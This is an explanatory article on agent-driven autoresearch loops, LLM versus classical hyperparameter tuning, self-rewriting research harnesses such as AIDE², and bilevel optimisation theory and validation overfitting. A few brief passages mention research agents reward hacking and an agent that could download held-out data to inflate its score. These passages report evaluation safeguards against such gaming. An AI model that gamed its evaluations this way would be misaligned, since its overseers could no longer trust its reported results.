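3. The script trains a small language model for five minutes, not counting start-up time.
4. The code in prepare.py computes the validation bits per byte, or val_bpb. This is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the validation text, so lower is better.
5. If val_bpb is lower than the incumbent's, the edit stays and the next experiment starts from it. Otherwise the agent goes back to the previous version.

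About 100 experiments fit in a night. The score doesn't depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so quite different architectures can be compared fairly. The fixed time limit also helps, because a bigger model scores better only if its gains outweigh the extra time each step takes. But Karpathy warns that the time limit also prevents people with different hardware from comparing their scores.

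The keep-or-discard rule in step 5 is simple, but *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), which describes a similar loop, observes that the rule forces greedy hill-climbing. Suppose a larger batch helps only together with a higher learning rate. An agent that tries the larger batch alone will get a worse score and discard the change, and it may never try the combination. The rule also relies on a single run, so an edit that does nothing can become the incumbent through a lucky random seed.

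Karpathy's own test lasted two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. The same 20 changes then made a larger model train 11% faster. The speedup is more informative than the success rate because the larger model was not used in the search, although it was still fairly small.

Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning, or AutoML, which companies such as Google and Microsoft had used for years. Karpathy answered that older methods for searching over architectures were "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its experiments. An experiment can settle this question, at least for one task.

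### Language models against classical tuners

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine tuning methods on Karpathy's task. Every method started from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991, and had 24 hours of training time on one graphics card, not counting the time language models spent producing proposals. The researchers repeated each search with three random seeds.

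Most methods searched a fixed space of 14 settings, including the depth of the network, two batch sizes and several learning rates. A program extracted these settings from train.py by collecting every constant whose name was in capitals, and the researchers set the range for each by hand. One method instead let a language model rewrite the whole of train.py, as in the original autoresearch. Choosing values for a fixed list of settings and rewriting the code are different problems, so their results need to be interpreted separately.

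| Method | What it may change | Best val_bpb (mean ± SD) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| SMAC (Bayesian optimisation with a random forest) | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| LLAMBO, Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
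| Language model, Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Language model, Qwen 27B | All of train.py | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Language model, Claude Opus 4.6 | All of train.py | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

The classical methods won easily in the fixed space. The plain language model, an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, hardly improved on the default and did worse than random search. Its changes from one trial to the next were about a seventh the size of TPE's. LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate, made large changes between trials and ran out of memory in almost half of them, even though its prompt listed the earlier crashes.

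Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding memory failures matters more than trying a wide variety of settings. The table only partly supports this. SMAC ran out of memory in over a third of its trials and still came close to TPE, while the plain language model almost never ran out and came last. A tuner evidently has to be reasonably good at both avoiding memory failures and trying varied settings.

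Language models did better when they could edit the code freely, provided they could code well enough. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters made no real progress (0.9910), and about nine in ten trials with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed, mostly because the new code crashed. Qwen 27B reached 0.9814, but the classical methods found equally good settings about four times as fast. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770, which is a tie with TPE, because the gap of 0.0002 is around a tenth of the variation between seeds and each method had only three seeds. Ferreira and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as falling short of TPE. People had chosen the ranges TPE searched, and the language model's thinking time was not counted, so it is hard to say which method had the larger advantage.

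Each language model in this experiment also got only one prompt, containing the current code and the history, and had to reply with a complete new script. Unlike the coding agents that Karpathy recommends, it could not run a quick calculation or look anything up.

The best results came from Centaur, a hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues designed. CMA-ES runs the search, but on about 30% of trials a language model receives CMA-ES's proposal and internal state (the centre, width and shape of the cloud) and may replace the proposal. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and also chose a different attention pattern, and the trial gave the best result so far in that search.

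With Qwen, Centaur's lead over TPE is too small to be meaningful. With Opus 4.6, the lead is 0.0029, a little over two standard errors, which is only suggestive with three seeds. How the language model helps is also less clear than the example implies. In the one search the researchers examined closely, it made 32% of the proposals but only 25% of the improvements, so it did slightly worse per trial than CMA-ES. When the language model controlled 80% of the trials, the 27B version's result worsened to 0.9902.

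Language models do better in later studies. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a workspace where it could write and run its own analyses between trials. The agent beat the best classical optimiser in four of five fields, including hyperparameter tuning, where it scored 0.554 against 0.432 for Bayesian optimisation (higher is better). A language model without the workspace also beat Bayesian optimisation there, scoring 0.519. In a separate comparison on a single tuning task, four of seven recent models beat the Bayesian reference, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scoring highest.

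*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests tuning methods on 30 machine learning projects from public code repositories, with only five trials per project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on the starting configuration in 77% of the projects, compared with 49% for random search and 40% for TPE.

The disagreement with Ferreira and colleagues is probably due to differences in the number of trials and in how the studies score the methods. TPE has very little data to work from after five trials, whereas it had more than 300 trials in the autoresearch experiment. Huai and colleagues also score the last trial instead of the best one, which penalizes a method that explores to the end. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, 70% of the score is an average over the whole search, so a fast start raises the score a lot. Language models start fast because they can use the meaning of the settings. When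 Chen and colleagues hid the names and purposes of the settings in six practical tasks, the agent's average fell from 0.595 to 0.465.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. The agent began the search, and TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that concentrates on promising regions, finished it. This scored 0.570, practically the same as using the agent throughout (0.569) and far better than TuRBO alone (0.475). So prior knowledge seems to matter most at the beginning, and a method that carefully tracks past results can take over later. Brunzema and colleagues combine the two differently, with an agent that controls a Bayesian optimiser and can overrule it or change its strategy during the search. They report substantially better results than Centaur's.

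### Bilevel Autoresearch

In all of these comparisons, people wrote the program that runs the search. Qu and Lu's system also rewrites that program. It has three levels, numbered 1, 1.5 and 2.

Level 1 is close to Karpathy's loop, except that the model proposes new values for existing settings in train.py instead of rewriting the script. It gives a one-sentence reason with each proposal.

Level 1.5 reviews the record after every five runs. It can freeze settings that have stopped producing gains, unfreeze them later, and add written advice for Level 1.

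Level 2 acts after the tenth and twentieth of the search's 30 runs and makes four calls to the model. In the first, the model reads the search program's source code and the record of the search, then suggests ideas from neighbouring fields. In the second, it criticises those ideas and selects one. In the third, it writes a specification, and in the fourth, it writes complete Python code. The system then inserts the code and keeps it if it passes the import test.

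Three of the new search methods went into use. One was a tabu search, which blocks proposals too close to recent ones. Another treated the choice of setting as a multi-armed bandit problem, balancing settings that had worked well against settings it had hardly tried. The third made the search vary different settings in turn.

In a preliminary experiment, a bug in the loading code made the system silently revert to the original search program every time, so none of the new code ran. Qu and Lu found the bug, discarded that experiment and started again.

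They then compared four groups of three searches. The table shows the change in val_bpb from the unedited script to the best version found.

| Group | Active levels | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 ± 0.002 |
| B | 1 and 1.5 | −0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 ± 0.006 |
| C | 1, 1.5 and 2 | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 | −0.045 ± 0.030 |
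| D | 1 and 2 | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 | −0.034 ± 0.031 |

Qu and Lu's headline claim of a fivefold improvement is group C's average gain divided by group A's. Two of the three searches in group C gained about six times as much as group A, but the third gained no more than the best search in group A.

With three searches per group, a Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally, does not show a statistically significant benefit. The averages differ by about 0.035, with a standard error of √(0.030²/3 + 0.002²/3), or about 0.017, so t is about 2.1. Nearly all the variation comes from group C, which leaves only about 2 degrees of freedom, so t would have to exceed 4.3 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The p-value is roughly 0.17. A 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from −0.038 to 0.108, which includes both zero and values much larger than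 the headline figure. Qu and Lu accept that three searches are too few and recommend at least ten.

A more serious problem than the sample size is that, according to the detailed records, almost all of the large gains came from one change, a reduction in the total batch size from 2¹⁹ tokens to 2¹⁸ or 2¹⁷. A smaller batch allows more training steps in five minutes. Groups A and B missed this change because the DeepSeek model always tried a larger batch first. Group A then kept repeating earlier proposals, with up to 22 rejections in a row. In group B, Level 1.5 froze the batch size after the failed increase, which also ruled out a decrease.

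Group D found the smaller batch in two of its three searches. But Qu and Lu report that the new code in group D was never successfully applied or validated. If it had no effect, group D amounts to three more searches with Level 1 alone. Across groups A and D, Level 1 alone would then have found the smaller batch in two of six searches, compared with two of three for the full system. This difference is weak evidence that the generated code improved the search.

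Lowering the batch size was not a difficult discovery. The default suited the more powerful graphics card for which Karpathy had written the script, and in his notes he advises people with smaller machines to lower it "a lot". Random search would also have tried a smaller batch size quickly, since about 60% of random draws for this setting fall below the default in the ranges that Ferreira and colleagues used. Qu and Lu didn't include random search or TPE in their comparison, so their experiment can't show whether a tabu search written by a language model does better than a few random trials.

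The full system used slightly more computing than the basic loop. Each Level 2 session takes about three minutes and four calls to the model, so two sessions add six minutes to 150 minutes of training. Level 1.5 also needs a few calls. Together, these additions use roughly as much computing as one extra training run. Group A wasted many more runs than that, so the extra computing probably doesn't explain the gain.

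Qu and Lu mention no holdout, and the result they report is the same val_bpb that the search uses to decide whether to keep a change. Each figure in the table is the score from a single run of the unedited script minus the best score from the runs that follow. The unedited script's score varied between 1.094 and 1.114 from one search to another, a range more than twice group A's average gain. An unlucky first run or a lucky later one can therefore inflate the figures. Running each final script several more times and scoring it on text that the search had never used would have removed much of this inflation.

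Researchers were more careful with a similar loop in economics, described in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026). An agent edits a script for combining forecasts and keeps the changes that lower the error. The researchers assembled the holdout, which covered 2017 to 2025, only after the search had finished, so the agent's working directory never contained it. They add that an agent with internet access could in principle download such data, and suggest cutting off the connection during the search.

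### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a loop that rewrites its own search program, a system called AIDE². Srikanth, Zhao and their colleagues all work for Weco AI, which sells a research agent of the kind they study, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

Its inner loop is a research agent working on a programming task, such as training a model to reach a high accuracy. The agent writes a solution, sees a public score, and tries again until it has spent a fixed sum of money, which covers both the language model and running the code. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data that the agent never sees. The agent's grade is its average private score over a set of tasks, with several runs of each.

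The outer loop rewrites the agent's harness, the code that controls how the agent searches, what it remembers and how it checks its work. A rewrite replaces the current harness only if it gets a higher grade. The agent's language model stays the same.

Separating the public and private scores changed which rewrites were accepted. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed to beat the incumbent had still beaten it on the public score. A loop with a single score, such as autoresearch, would have accepted them. The fixed budget also prevents an agent from raising its grade by simply spending more on each task. It doesn't cover the outer search, in which every new agent has to work through the whole set of tasks.

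In the main experiment, Weco's commercial agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites other agents that run on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Those agents don't rewrite themselves, although the paper's title refers to self-improvement. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues used one of the improved agents as the rewriter, but the results were inconclusive.

Over eight days the outer loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 that the commercial agent scored on the same tasks. Two more runs of the whole process accepted two and four rewrites, so the first run wasn't a fluke, though it may have gone better than usual.

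The grade is noisy. Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, and the average accepted rewrite added about 0.011. Some of the seven accepted rewrites may have been chosen by luck, and later rewrites build on them. The final grade is also somewhat inflated because the outer loop uses the private data to choose among its candidates, so the private data serves as validation data.

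A fair test therefore needs tasks that had no influence on the search, and Srikanth and colleagues used four external benchmarks. ALE-Bench uses problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research code from ten areas of machine learning. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any in the search. AIDE₀ below is the starting agent, and AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the incumbents accepted at steps 47 and 85. Higher scores are better, and the ± figures are standard errors.

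| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Weco's commercial agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both later agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark, and on most of them by several standard errors. This is much better evidence than anything in Bilevel Autoresearch, because these benchmarks played no part in choosing the agents. The improvement between steps 47 and 85 is less certain, because AIDE₈₅ is clearly ahead only on ALE-Bench.

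Srikanth and colleagues also say that AIDE₈₅ matches or exceeds the commercial agent, which human engineers spent two years developing, on all four benchmarks. That is correct, but the four results differ in strength. AIDE₈₅ has a large lead on ALE-Bench. Its lead is about one standard error on MLE-Bench and practically zero on FML-Bench, so those two results are best read as ties. The weather result rests on one task with three runs per agent. AIDE₈₅ found much the same improvement in all three runs, while the commercial agent found a comparable one at most once.

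AIDE₈₅'s win on ALE-Bench is also weaker evidence against human engineering than it seems, because the commercial agent scored slightly below AIDE₀, a deliberately simplified version of an older Weco agent, on that benchmark. Two years of engineering had apparently brought no advantage on contest problems under these conditions, so the commercial agent was easy to beat there. FML-Bench is a harder comparison. The commercial agent scored above six agents from other studies, including autoresearch, though the leading agents were close together, and AIDE₈₅ only matched it. On a fifth set of tasks, AIDE₈₅ was less prone to reward hacking than either the starting agent or the commercial one.

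Srikanth and colleagues checked whether the new harness helps only the model it evolved with. They ran AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with three language models, at a budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench the new harness helped all three, and Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE₈₅ (1858) scored higher than the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 with AIDE₀ (1796). Part of that gap comes from a flaw in AIDE₀, which puts its entire history into every prompt. In 48 of its ALE-Bench runs at this budget, the prompt grew too long for the model and the run ended early. AIDE₈₅ works from a short summary and never had this problem. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model there, the two harnesses scored about the same.

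## When is the outer search guaranteed to find a good answer?

There is no proof that an outer loop that rewrites code will find a good pipeline. Researchers have proved convergence theorems for outer loops that follow hypergradients, but these theorems assume an inner problem much simpler than training a neural network, and most guarantee something weaker than finding the best settings.

### What the theorems assume

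Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Approximate Implicit Differentiation*, list a typical set of assumptions:

- For every λ, the training loss is strongly convex in the weights θ. It curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount μ, so it has exactly one minimum.
- Both losses are smooth. Their gradients change at no more than a fixed rate L, with similar limits on the steepness of the validation loss and on the second derivatives of the training loss.
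- Gradients from random batches of data are correct on average, and their noise is limited.
- The validation loss cannot fall without limit.

The guarantee depends mostly on the first assumption, which makes the trained weights a smooth function of λ, so the hypergradient exists everywhere and changes gradually. Its rate of change depends on the condition number κ = L/μ, roughly the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In the worst case this rate grows as κ³, so the outer loop has to take tiny steps when κ is large, which means the bowl is long and narrow.

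Ridge regression satisfies the first assumption, but only barely when the penalty λ is small. If the data alone give curvatures from 0 to 1, κ is 2 at λ = 1 but about 100,000 at λ = 10⁻⁵. The theorem's guarantee has to hold for the worst λ that the outer loop is allowed to try.

### What they deliver

The usual goal is an ε-stationary point, where the size of the hypergradient is at most ε. Zhou and colleagues aim for this because finding the global minimum of a non-convex function can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

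A small hypergradient doesn't imply a good score. In the single-weight example used earlier to compute hypergradients, training ends at θ = 2/(1 + λ) and the validation loss is ½(θ − 1)². At λ = 99, the penalty is so strong that small changes to it barely affect the validation loss. The hypergradient is only about 0.0002, so the point passes a strict test of stationarity, but the validation loss is 0.48, compared with zero at λ = 1.

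Chen, Ji and Zhang (2025), in *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization*, give a representative rate. With exact gradients and a strongly convex inner problem, known algorithms reach an ε-stationary point after at most about

κ^(7/2) / ε²

gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithms and constants such as how far the starting score is above the best one. (This upper bound uses a slightly broader definition of κ.) Reducing ε tenfold therefore costs 100 times as much, and a tenfold rise in κ costs about 3,200 times as much. They also prove that no algorithm of this kind can guarantee fewer than about κ^(5/2)/ε² evaluations. For quadratic inner problems such as ridge regression, existing methods achieve that lower figure.

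These bounds show that nesting makes the problem harder. In a minimax problem, where the inner level works against the outer one, the corresponding lower bound is √κ/ε². At κ = 100, the two lower bounds differ by a factor of 10,000.

Noisy gradients make the guarantees much weaker. Chen, Ji and Zhang cite an upper bound of κ⁹/ε⁴ for methods that solve the inner problem carefully before every outer step. Zhou and colleagues analyse a method that takes only one inner step per outer step, and their bound is κ¹⁴/ε⁴ in the same units. These upper bounds may reflect the difficulty of the proof more than the behaviour of the algorithm. Most of them also concern the average over many runs. The theorem by Kong and colleagues holds with high probability for a single run, which is more useful to someone with only one run to examine.

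### When training can end in many places

Neural networks usually have more weights than they need, so many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. An example with two weights shows why this matters. Let the training loss be (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)² and the validation loss (θ₁ − 1)². Every point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 minimises the training loss.

The gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts. From (0, 0) it ends at (½, ½), with a validation loss of 0.25. From (1, 0) it doesn't move, because the training loss is already zero, as is the validation loss. In general, for quadratic losses, gradient descent ends at the minimum nearest to its starting point (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022, *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*). The end point also depends on the optimiser. An optimiser that gives θ₁ three times the step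 size of θ₂ goes from (0, 0) to (¾, ¼), where the validation loss is 0.0625.

The starting point can also change which meta-parameter is best. Suppose the training loss is (θ₁ + θ₂ − λ)² and the outer loop chooses λ to bring θ₁ to 1. Training from (0, 0) ends with θ₁ = λ/2, so the best λ is 2. Training from (1, 0) ends with θ₁ = (1 + λ)/2, so the best λ is 1. An outer loop that finds the best λ for one starting point therefore returns the wrong λ for the other.

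Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic convention gives any reason to prefer one λ to another here. Under the optimistic convention, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = λ − 1, which minimizes the validation loss, so every λ has zero loss. Under the pessimistic convention, every λ has infinite loss because θ₁ can be as large as we like. Vicol and colleagues doubt that either convention is useful for tuning hyperparameters, since ordinary training aims for neither the best nor the worst validation score.

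Implicit differentiation also has a problem here, because the training loss is flat along the line of minima and its Hessian therefore has no inverse. A truncated Neumann series still gives an estimate, but it mostly leaves out the flat directions, and the result depends on the length of the series. In one experiment by Vicol and colleagues, the outer loop adjusted the heights of 13 artificial data points so that a curve trained on them would pass through a single real point. Series of different lengths produced quite different sets of points, although the curve trained on each set passed through the real point.

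### Warm and cold restarts

Each outer step can either retrain the model from the same initial weights (a cold start) or continue from the weights left by the previous outer step (a warm start). A warm start takes much less computation. Vicol and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the training loss is strongly convex and every round of training runs to convergence. Otherwise, the weights of a warm-started model can still depend on earlier settings.

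Suppose the outer loop can choose between two training examples. The model fits example A perfectly when θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and example B when θ₁ = 0. From (0, 0), cold training on B leaves the weights at (0, 0). Warm training on A and then B moves them to (½, ½) and then (0, ½). Both runs end with the outer loop choosing B, but in the warm run θ₂ is still ½ from the training on A. If the outer loop keeps alternating, the weights approach (0, 1), the only point that fits both examples, so the model has in effect trained on both even though it only ever had one at a time.

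Vicol and colleagues found the same effect on real images. Their outer loop designed one artificial image, with a label that could be spread over all ten classes. The inner loop trained a linear classifier on that image alone, and the outer score was the classifier's accuracy on real images. They also tried ten artificial images, and a second task in which the outer loop tuned a small network that alters the training images.

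| Task | Cold start | Warm start | Warm start, then retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), one artificial image | 30.7% | 90.8% | 12.9% |
| MNIST, ten artificial images | 89.1% | 97.5% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one artificial image | 17.6% | 50.3% | 10.2% |
| MNIST, tuned image alterations | 84.9% | 92.8% | 9.2% |

The warm-started models look far better at first, but their accuracy falls close to the 10% expected from guessing when they are retrained with the final settings. The artificial image changed throughout the search, and every version affected the weights. Reproducing the model would therefore require the whole sequence of settings, not just the final λ.

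One artificial image is an extreme case, and warm starts aren't always a mistake. Population-based training relies on them when it copies weights between models, and it produces a schedule of settings rather than one fixed choice. Vicol and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of weight penalties and added noise in which retraining from scratch did better than keeping the warm-started model. Their analysis leaves out learning rates and momentum, which affect the path of training but not the set of minima.

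### Replacing the inner problem with a penalty

Penalty methods avoid both unrolling and the inverse Hessian. They treat training as a constraint: the weights must have a training loss no higher than v(λ), the lowest that is possible under λ. They then turn the constraint into a penalty and minimise

F(λ, θ) + c[G(λ, θ) − v(λ)]

over λ and θ together. A large coefficient c makes poorly trained weights expensive.

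In the single-weight example at λ = 0, full training ends at θ = 2. With c = 10, the penalised problem gives θ = 1.909, slightly closer to the value that minimises the validation loss. The method takes the derivative of the training loss with respect to λ at each of these values of θ and multiplies the difference by c, so it needs only first derivatives. This gives a hypergradient of −1.78. With c = 100 it is −1.98, and the exact value is −2.

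In exchange, the method has to train two copies of the model, one with the penalty and one without, to estimate v(λ). Chen, Ji and Zhang note that c has to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, and a large c magnifies training errors. At c = 100, an error of 0.001 in one of the two weights shifts the hypergradient by about 0.2. The penalised copy also trains partly on the validation loss, so the outer loop evaluates λ using a model that its own pipeline doesn't produce. In the two-weight example, the penalised copy goes straight to (1, 0), the optimistic solution, which ordinary training from (0, 0) would never find.

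Some penalty methods allow the inner problem to have many minima if the training loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. This requires the squared size of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. Gradient descent then can't get stuck at a worse point, because the gradient is zero only at a global minimum. *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method* (2023) uses the condition to show that when the training loss is close to its lowest value, the weights are close to some minimum. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) proves that under the same condition a simple penalty method needs about κ⁴/ε² gradient evaluations, so its dependence on ε is as good as in the strongly convex case.

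The theorem's full assumption is that the PL condition holds, with the same constant, for the training loss plus any small multiple of the validation loss. Every minimum of the training loss must then stay close to a minimum of this combined loss as the multiple shrinks to zero. But the minima of the combined loss approach only the training minima with the lowest validation loss. The theorem therefore allows training to have many possible endpoints only if they all have the same validation loss, which they don't in the two-weight example.

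Other methods require only that the inner gradient be zero. *Exact-Penalty Prox-Linear Methods for Bilevel Optimization with ℓ₁ Lower-Level Gradient Penalty* (Zheng, Li and Li, 2026) penalises the size of the gradient and shows that, under regularity assumptions, a large enough finite penalty enforces the condition exactly. For a non-convex loss, however, the gradient is also zero at saddle points, which are minima in some directions and maxima in others, and at maxima.

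*To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a point has zero inner gradient and zero outer loss but is not a solution. The inner loss is ¼θ⁴ − ½λθ², the outer loss is (λ − 2)² + θ², and the point is λ = 2, θ = 0. There, θ is at a local maximum of the inner loss, so actual training would move away to θ = ±1.41, where the outer loss is 2. The optimum is λ = 1.5, with an outer loss of 1.75. Four earlier methods stopped at inner points that were not minima.

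Zhang and colleagues' own method, PROBE, perturbs the weights to escape such points and finds the true optimum. Its error shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/5) after T iterations, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 300 times as many iterations. This is one of the few guarantees that doesn't require a convex or PL training loss. It assumes that every saddle point has a direction that curves downwards. It ensures only that training reaches a local minimum of the training loss, and doesn't determine which one.

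### Why no general guarantee is likely

Better algorithms can't remove all of these difficulties. The validation score can jump even when the training loss is convex. In an example that Chen, Xu and Zhang take from a 1987 paper, the inner loss is λθ, with θ between 0 and 1, and the outer loss is λ² + θ². Training gives θ = 1 when λ is negative and θ = 0 when it is positive. As λ rises toward 0, the outer loss levels off near 1 and the hypergradient shrinks to nothing, so neither indicates that the loss will drop to about 0 once λ turns positive.

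*Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) proves that two perfectly smooth losses can produce nearly any outer objective, including ones with jumps throughout. Code showing that both losses are smooth is therefore no evidence that the outer objective is smooth.

A second set of results concerns computing time. A linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, is easy for computers. Nesting one inside another makes the problem NP-hard, as Jeroslow showed in 1985. An algorithm that solved every such problem in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grew no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would do the same for thousands of other problems that seem to have no fast solution. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, set out which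 restrictions help:

| Variables | No restriction | Few outer variables | Few inner variables | Few variables in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | NP-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Integer | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial time |

NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed answer means showing that no inner solution beats the one given. The continuous problem remains NP-complete with just one outer variable, so limiting the outer loop to a few meta-parameters doesn't make it easy. A small inner problem does help, but training a neural network is a large one. Bolte and colleagues show that when the two losses are polynomials of degree five or less, the problem is at least as hard as the Σ₂ᵖ-complete ones.

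In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, with a machine-checked proof. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Any hardness result that relied on this conjecture has lost its support, but the results in the table don't rely on it. They show that one problem is at least as hard as another, and they rule out polynomial-time algorithms if P and NP differ, which is still an open question. NP-hardness doesn't by itself show that a problem takes exponential time.

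These are worst-case results about finding the best answer. Chen, Xu and Zhang show that even a point with a small hypergradient can be out of reach. Their proof counts gradient evaluations and doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. The inner problem is a chain of weights, each tied to its neighbour. It has a single minimum, but the curvature in its flattest direction shrinks as the chain grows. Each gradient evaluation passes information along by at most one link, and the outer loss depends only on the second half of the chain. With a chain of 2,000 weights and 100 outer steps of 10 inner steps each, no information reaches the outer loss in time, so the search stays exactly where it started, even though the outer objective is the simple curve ½(λ + 1)². The result covers most standard algorithms. A larger budget would solve this chain, but any fixed budget fails on a long enough chain.

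### Deep networks and code

Deep networks break the central assumption, so the usual theorems can't be used to predict whether a hypergradient search on one will succeed. A guarantee does exist for the narrower problem in which the number of training steps, the random seed and the order of the data are fixed, and every operation is smooth. Training with a given λ then always ends in the same place, and the validation loss is a smooth function of λ, so small enough gradient steps will reach a stationary point. But the known limit on how fast the hypergradient can change grows exponentially with the number of training steps, so the gradient steps may have to be too small to be useful. The guarantee also doesn't extend to other seeds, but retraining from scratch with several of them tests whether the chosen settings still work.

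A search over code has no hypergradient, so the idea of a stationary point doesn't apply. Random search has a modest guarantee that doesn't require smoothness. If 5% of the draws from the search space are good, 59 independent draws have about a 95% chance of including at least one good one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The scores must be accurate enough to identify it, and "good" only means good compared with other draws from the same space.

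A language model that edits code doesn't have even this guarantee, because nobody knows how likely it is to propose a good edit, and each proposal depends on the ones before. Keeping only improvements ensures that the recorded score never gets worse, but the search can still stop far from the best available program, as Qu and Lu's basic loop did when it missed the smaller batch size. Adding some random draws from a fixed list of settings would restore the guarantee, but only for the settings on that list.

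## How badly does the outer search overfit its validation data?

An outer search can work as intended and still produce a score that is too high. It keeps the candidate with the best score, and that score usually includes some luck in which examples ended up in the validation data.

### Selection alone

Suppose that every candidate is truly 90% accurate and that the search scores each one on 1,000 examples. The standard error of a score is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A single score is right on average, but the best of several is not:

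| Independent candidates | Average best score | Excess over true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 91.5% | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 92.4% | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 93.1% | 3.1 points |

In the last three rows, the excess is 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 standard errors. This is the average distance above the mean of the largest draw from a bell curve, with one draw per candidate. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Using four times as many validation examples halves the standard error, and therefore the excess.

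Choosing the luckiest candidate here only inflates the accuracy estimate, because all the candidates are equally good. If their true accuracies also vary around 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the top scorer among 100 candidates scores about 93.4% on average, but its true accuracy is about 91.7%. Half of its apparent lead over the average candidate is therefore luck. The truly best candidate would average 92.4%, so choosing by noisy scores loses about 0.7 points of real accuracy.

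The table assumes that the candidates make unrelated mistakes. Real candidates are often small edits of one another, and an unusually easy validation set raises all their scores together without favouring any of them. If two classifiers are each 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, exactly one of them is right on about 180 of the 1,000 examples. If that number is only 18, their errors have a correlation of 0.9. With that correlation among 100 candidates, the expected excess for the best one is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), which reduces it from 2.4 points to about 0.75. The whole group can still score a point too high or too low, and the two are equally likely.

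Adaptive reuse can have the opposite effect. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no validation labels, and the candidates are 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set will get about 55% of the labels right. But a search can also use the scores to build a new candidate. It flips every guess in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all the sets now score slightly above 50% (51.3% on average). It then takes a majority vote for each label. The vote gets about 79% of the validation labels right, but only 50% of new ones. Each score reveals a little about the validation labels, and the vote combines this information.

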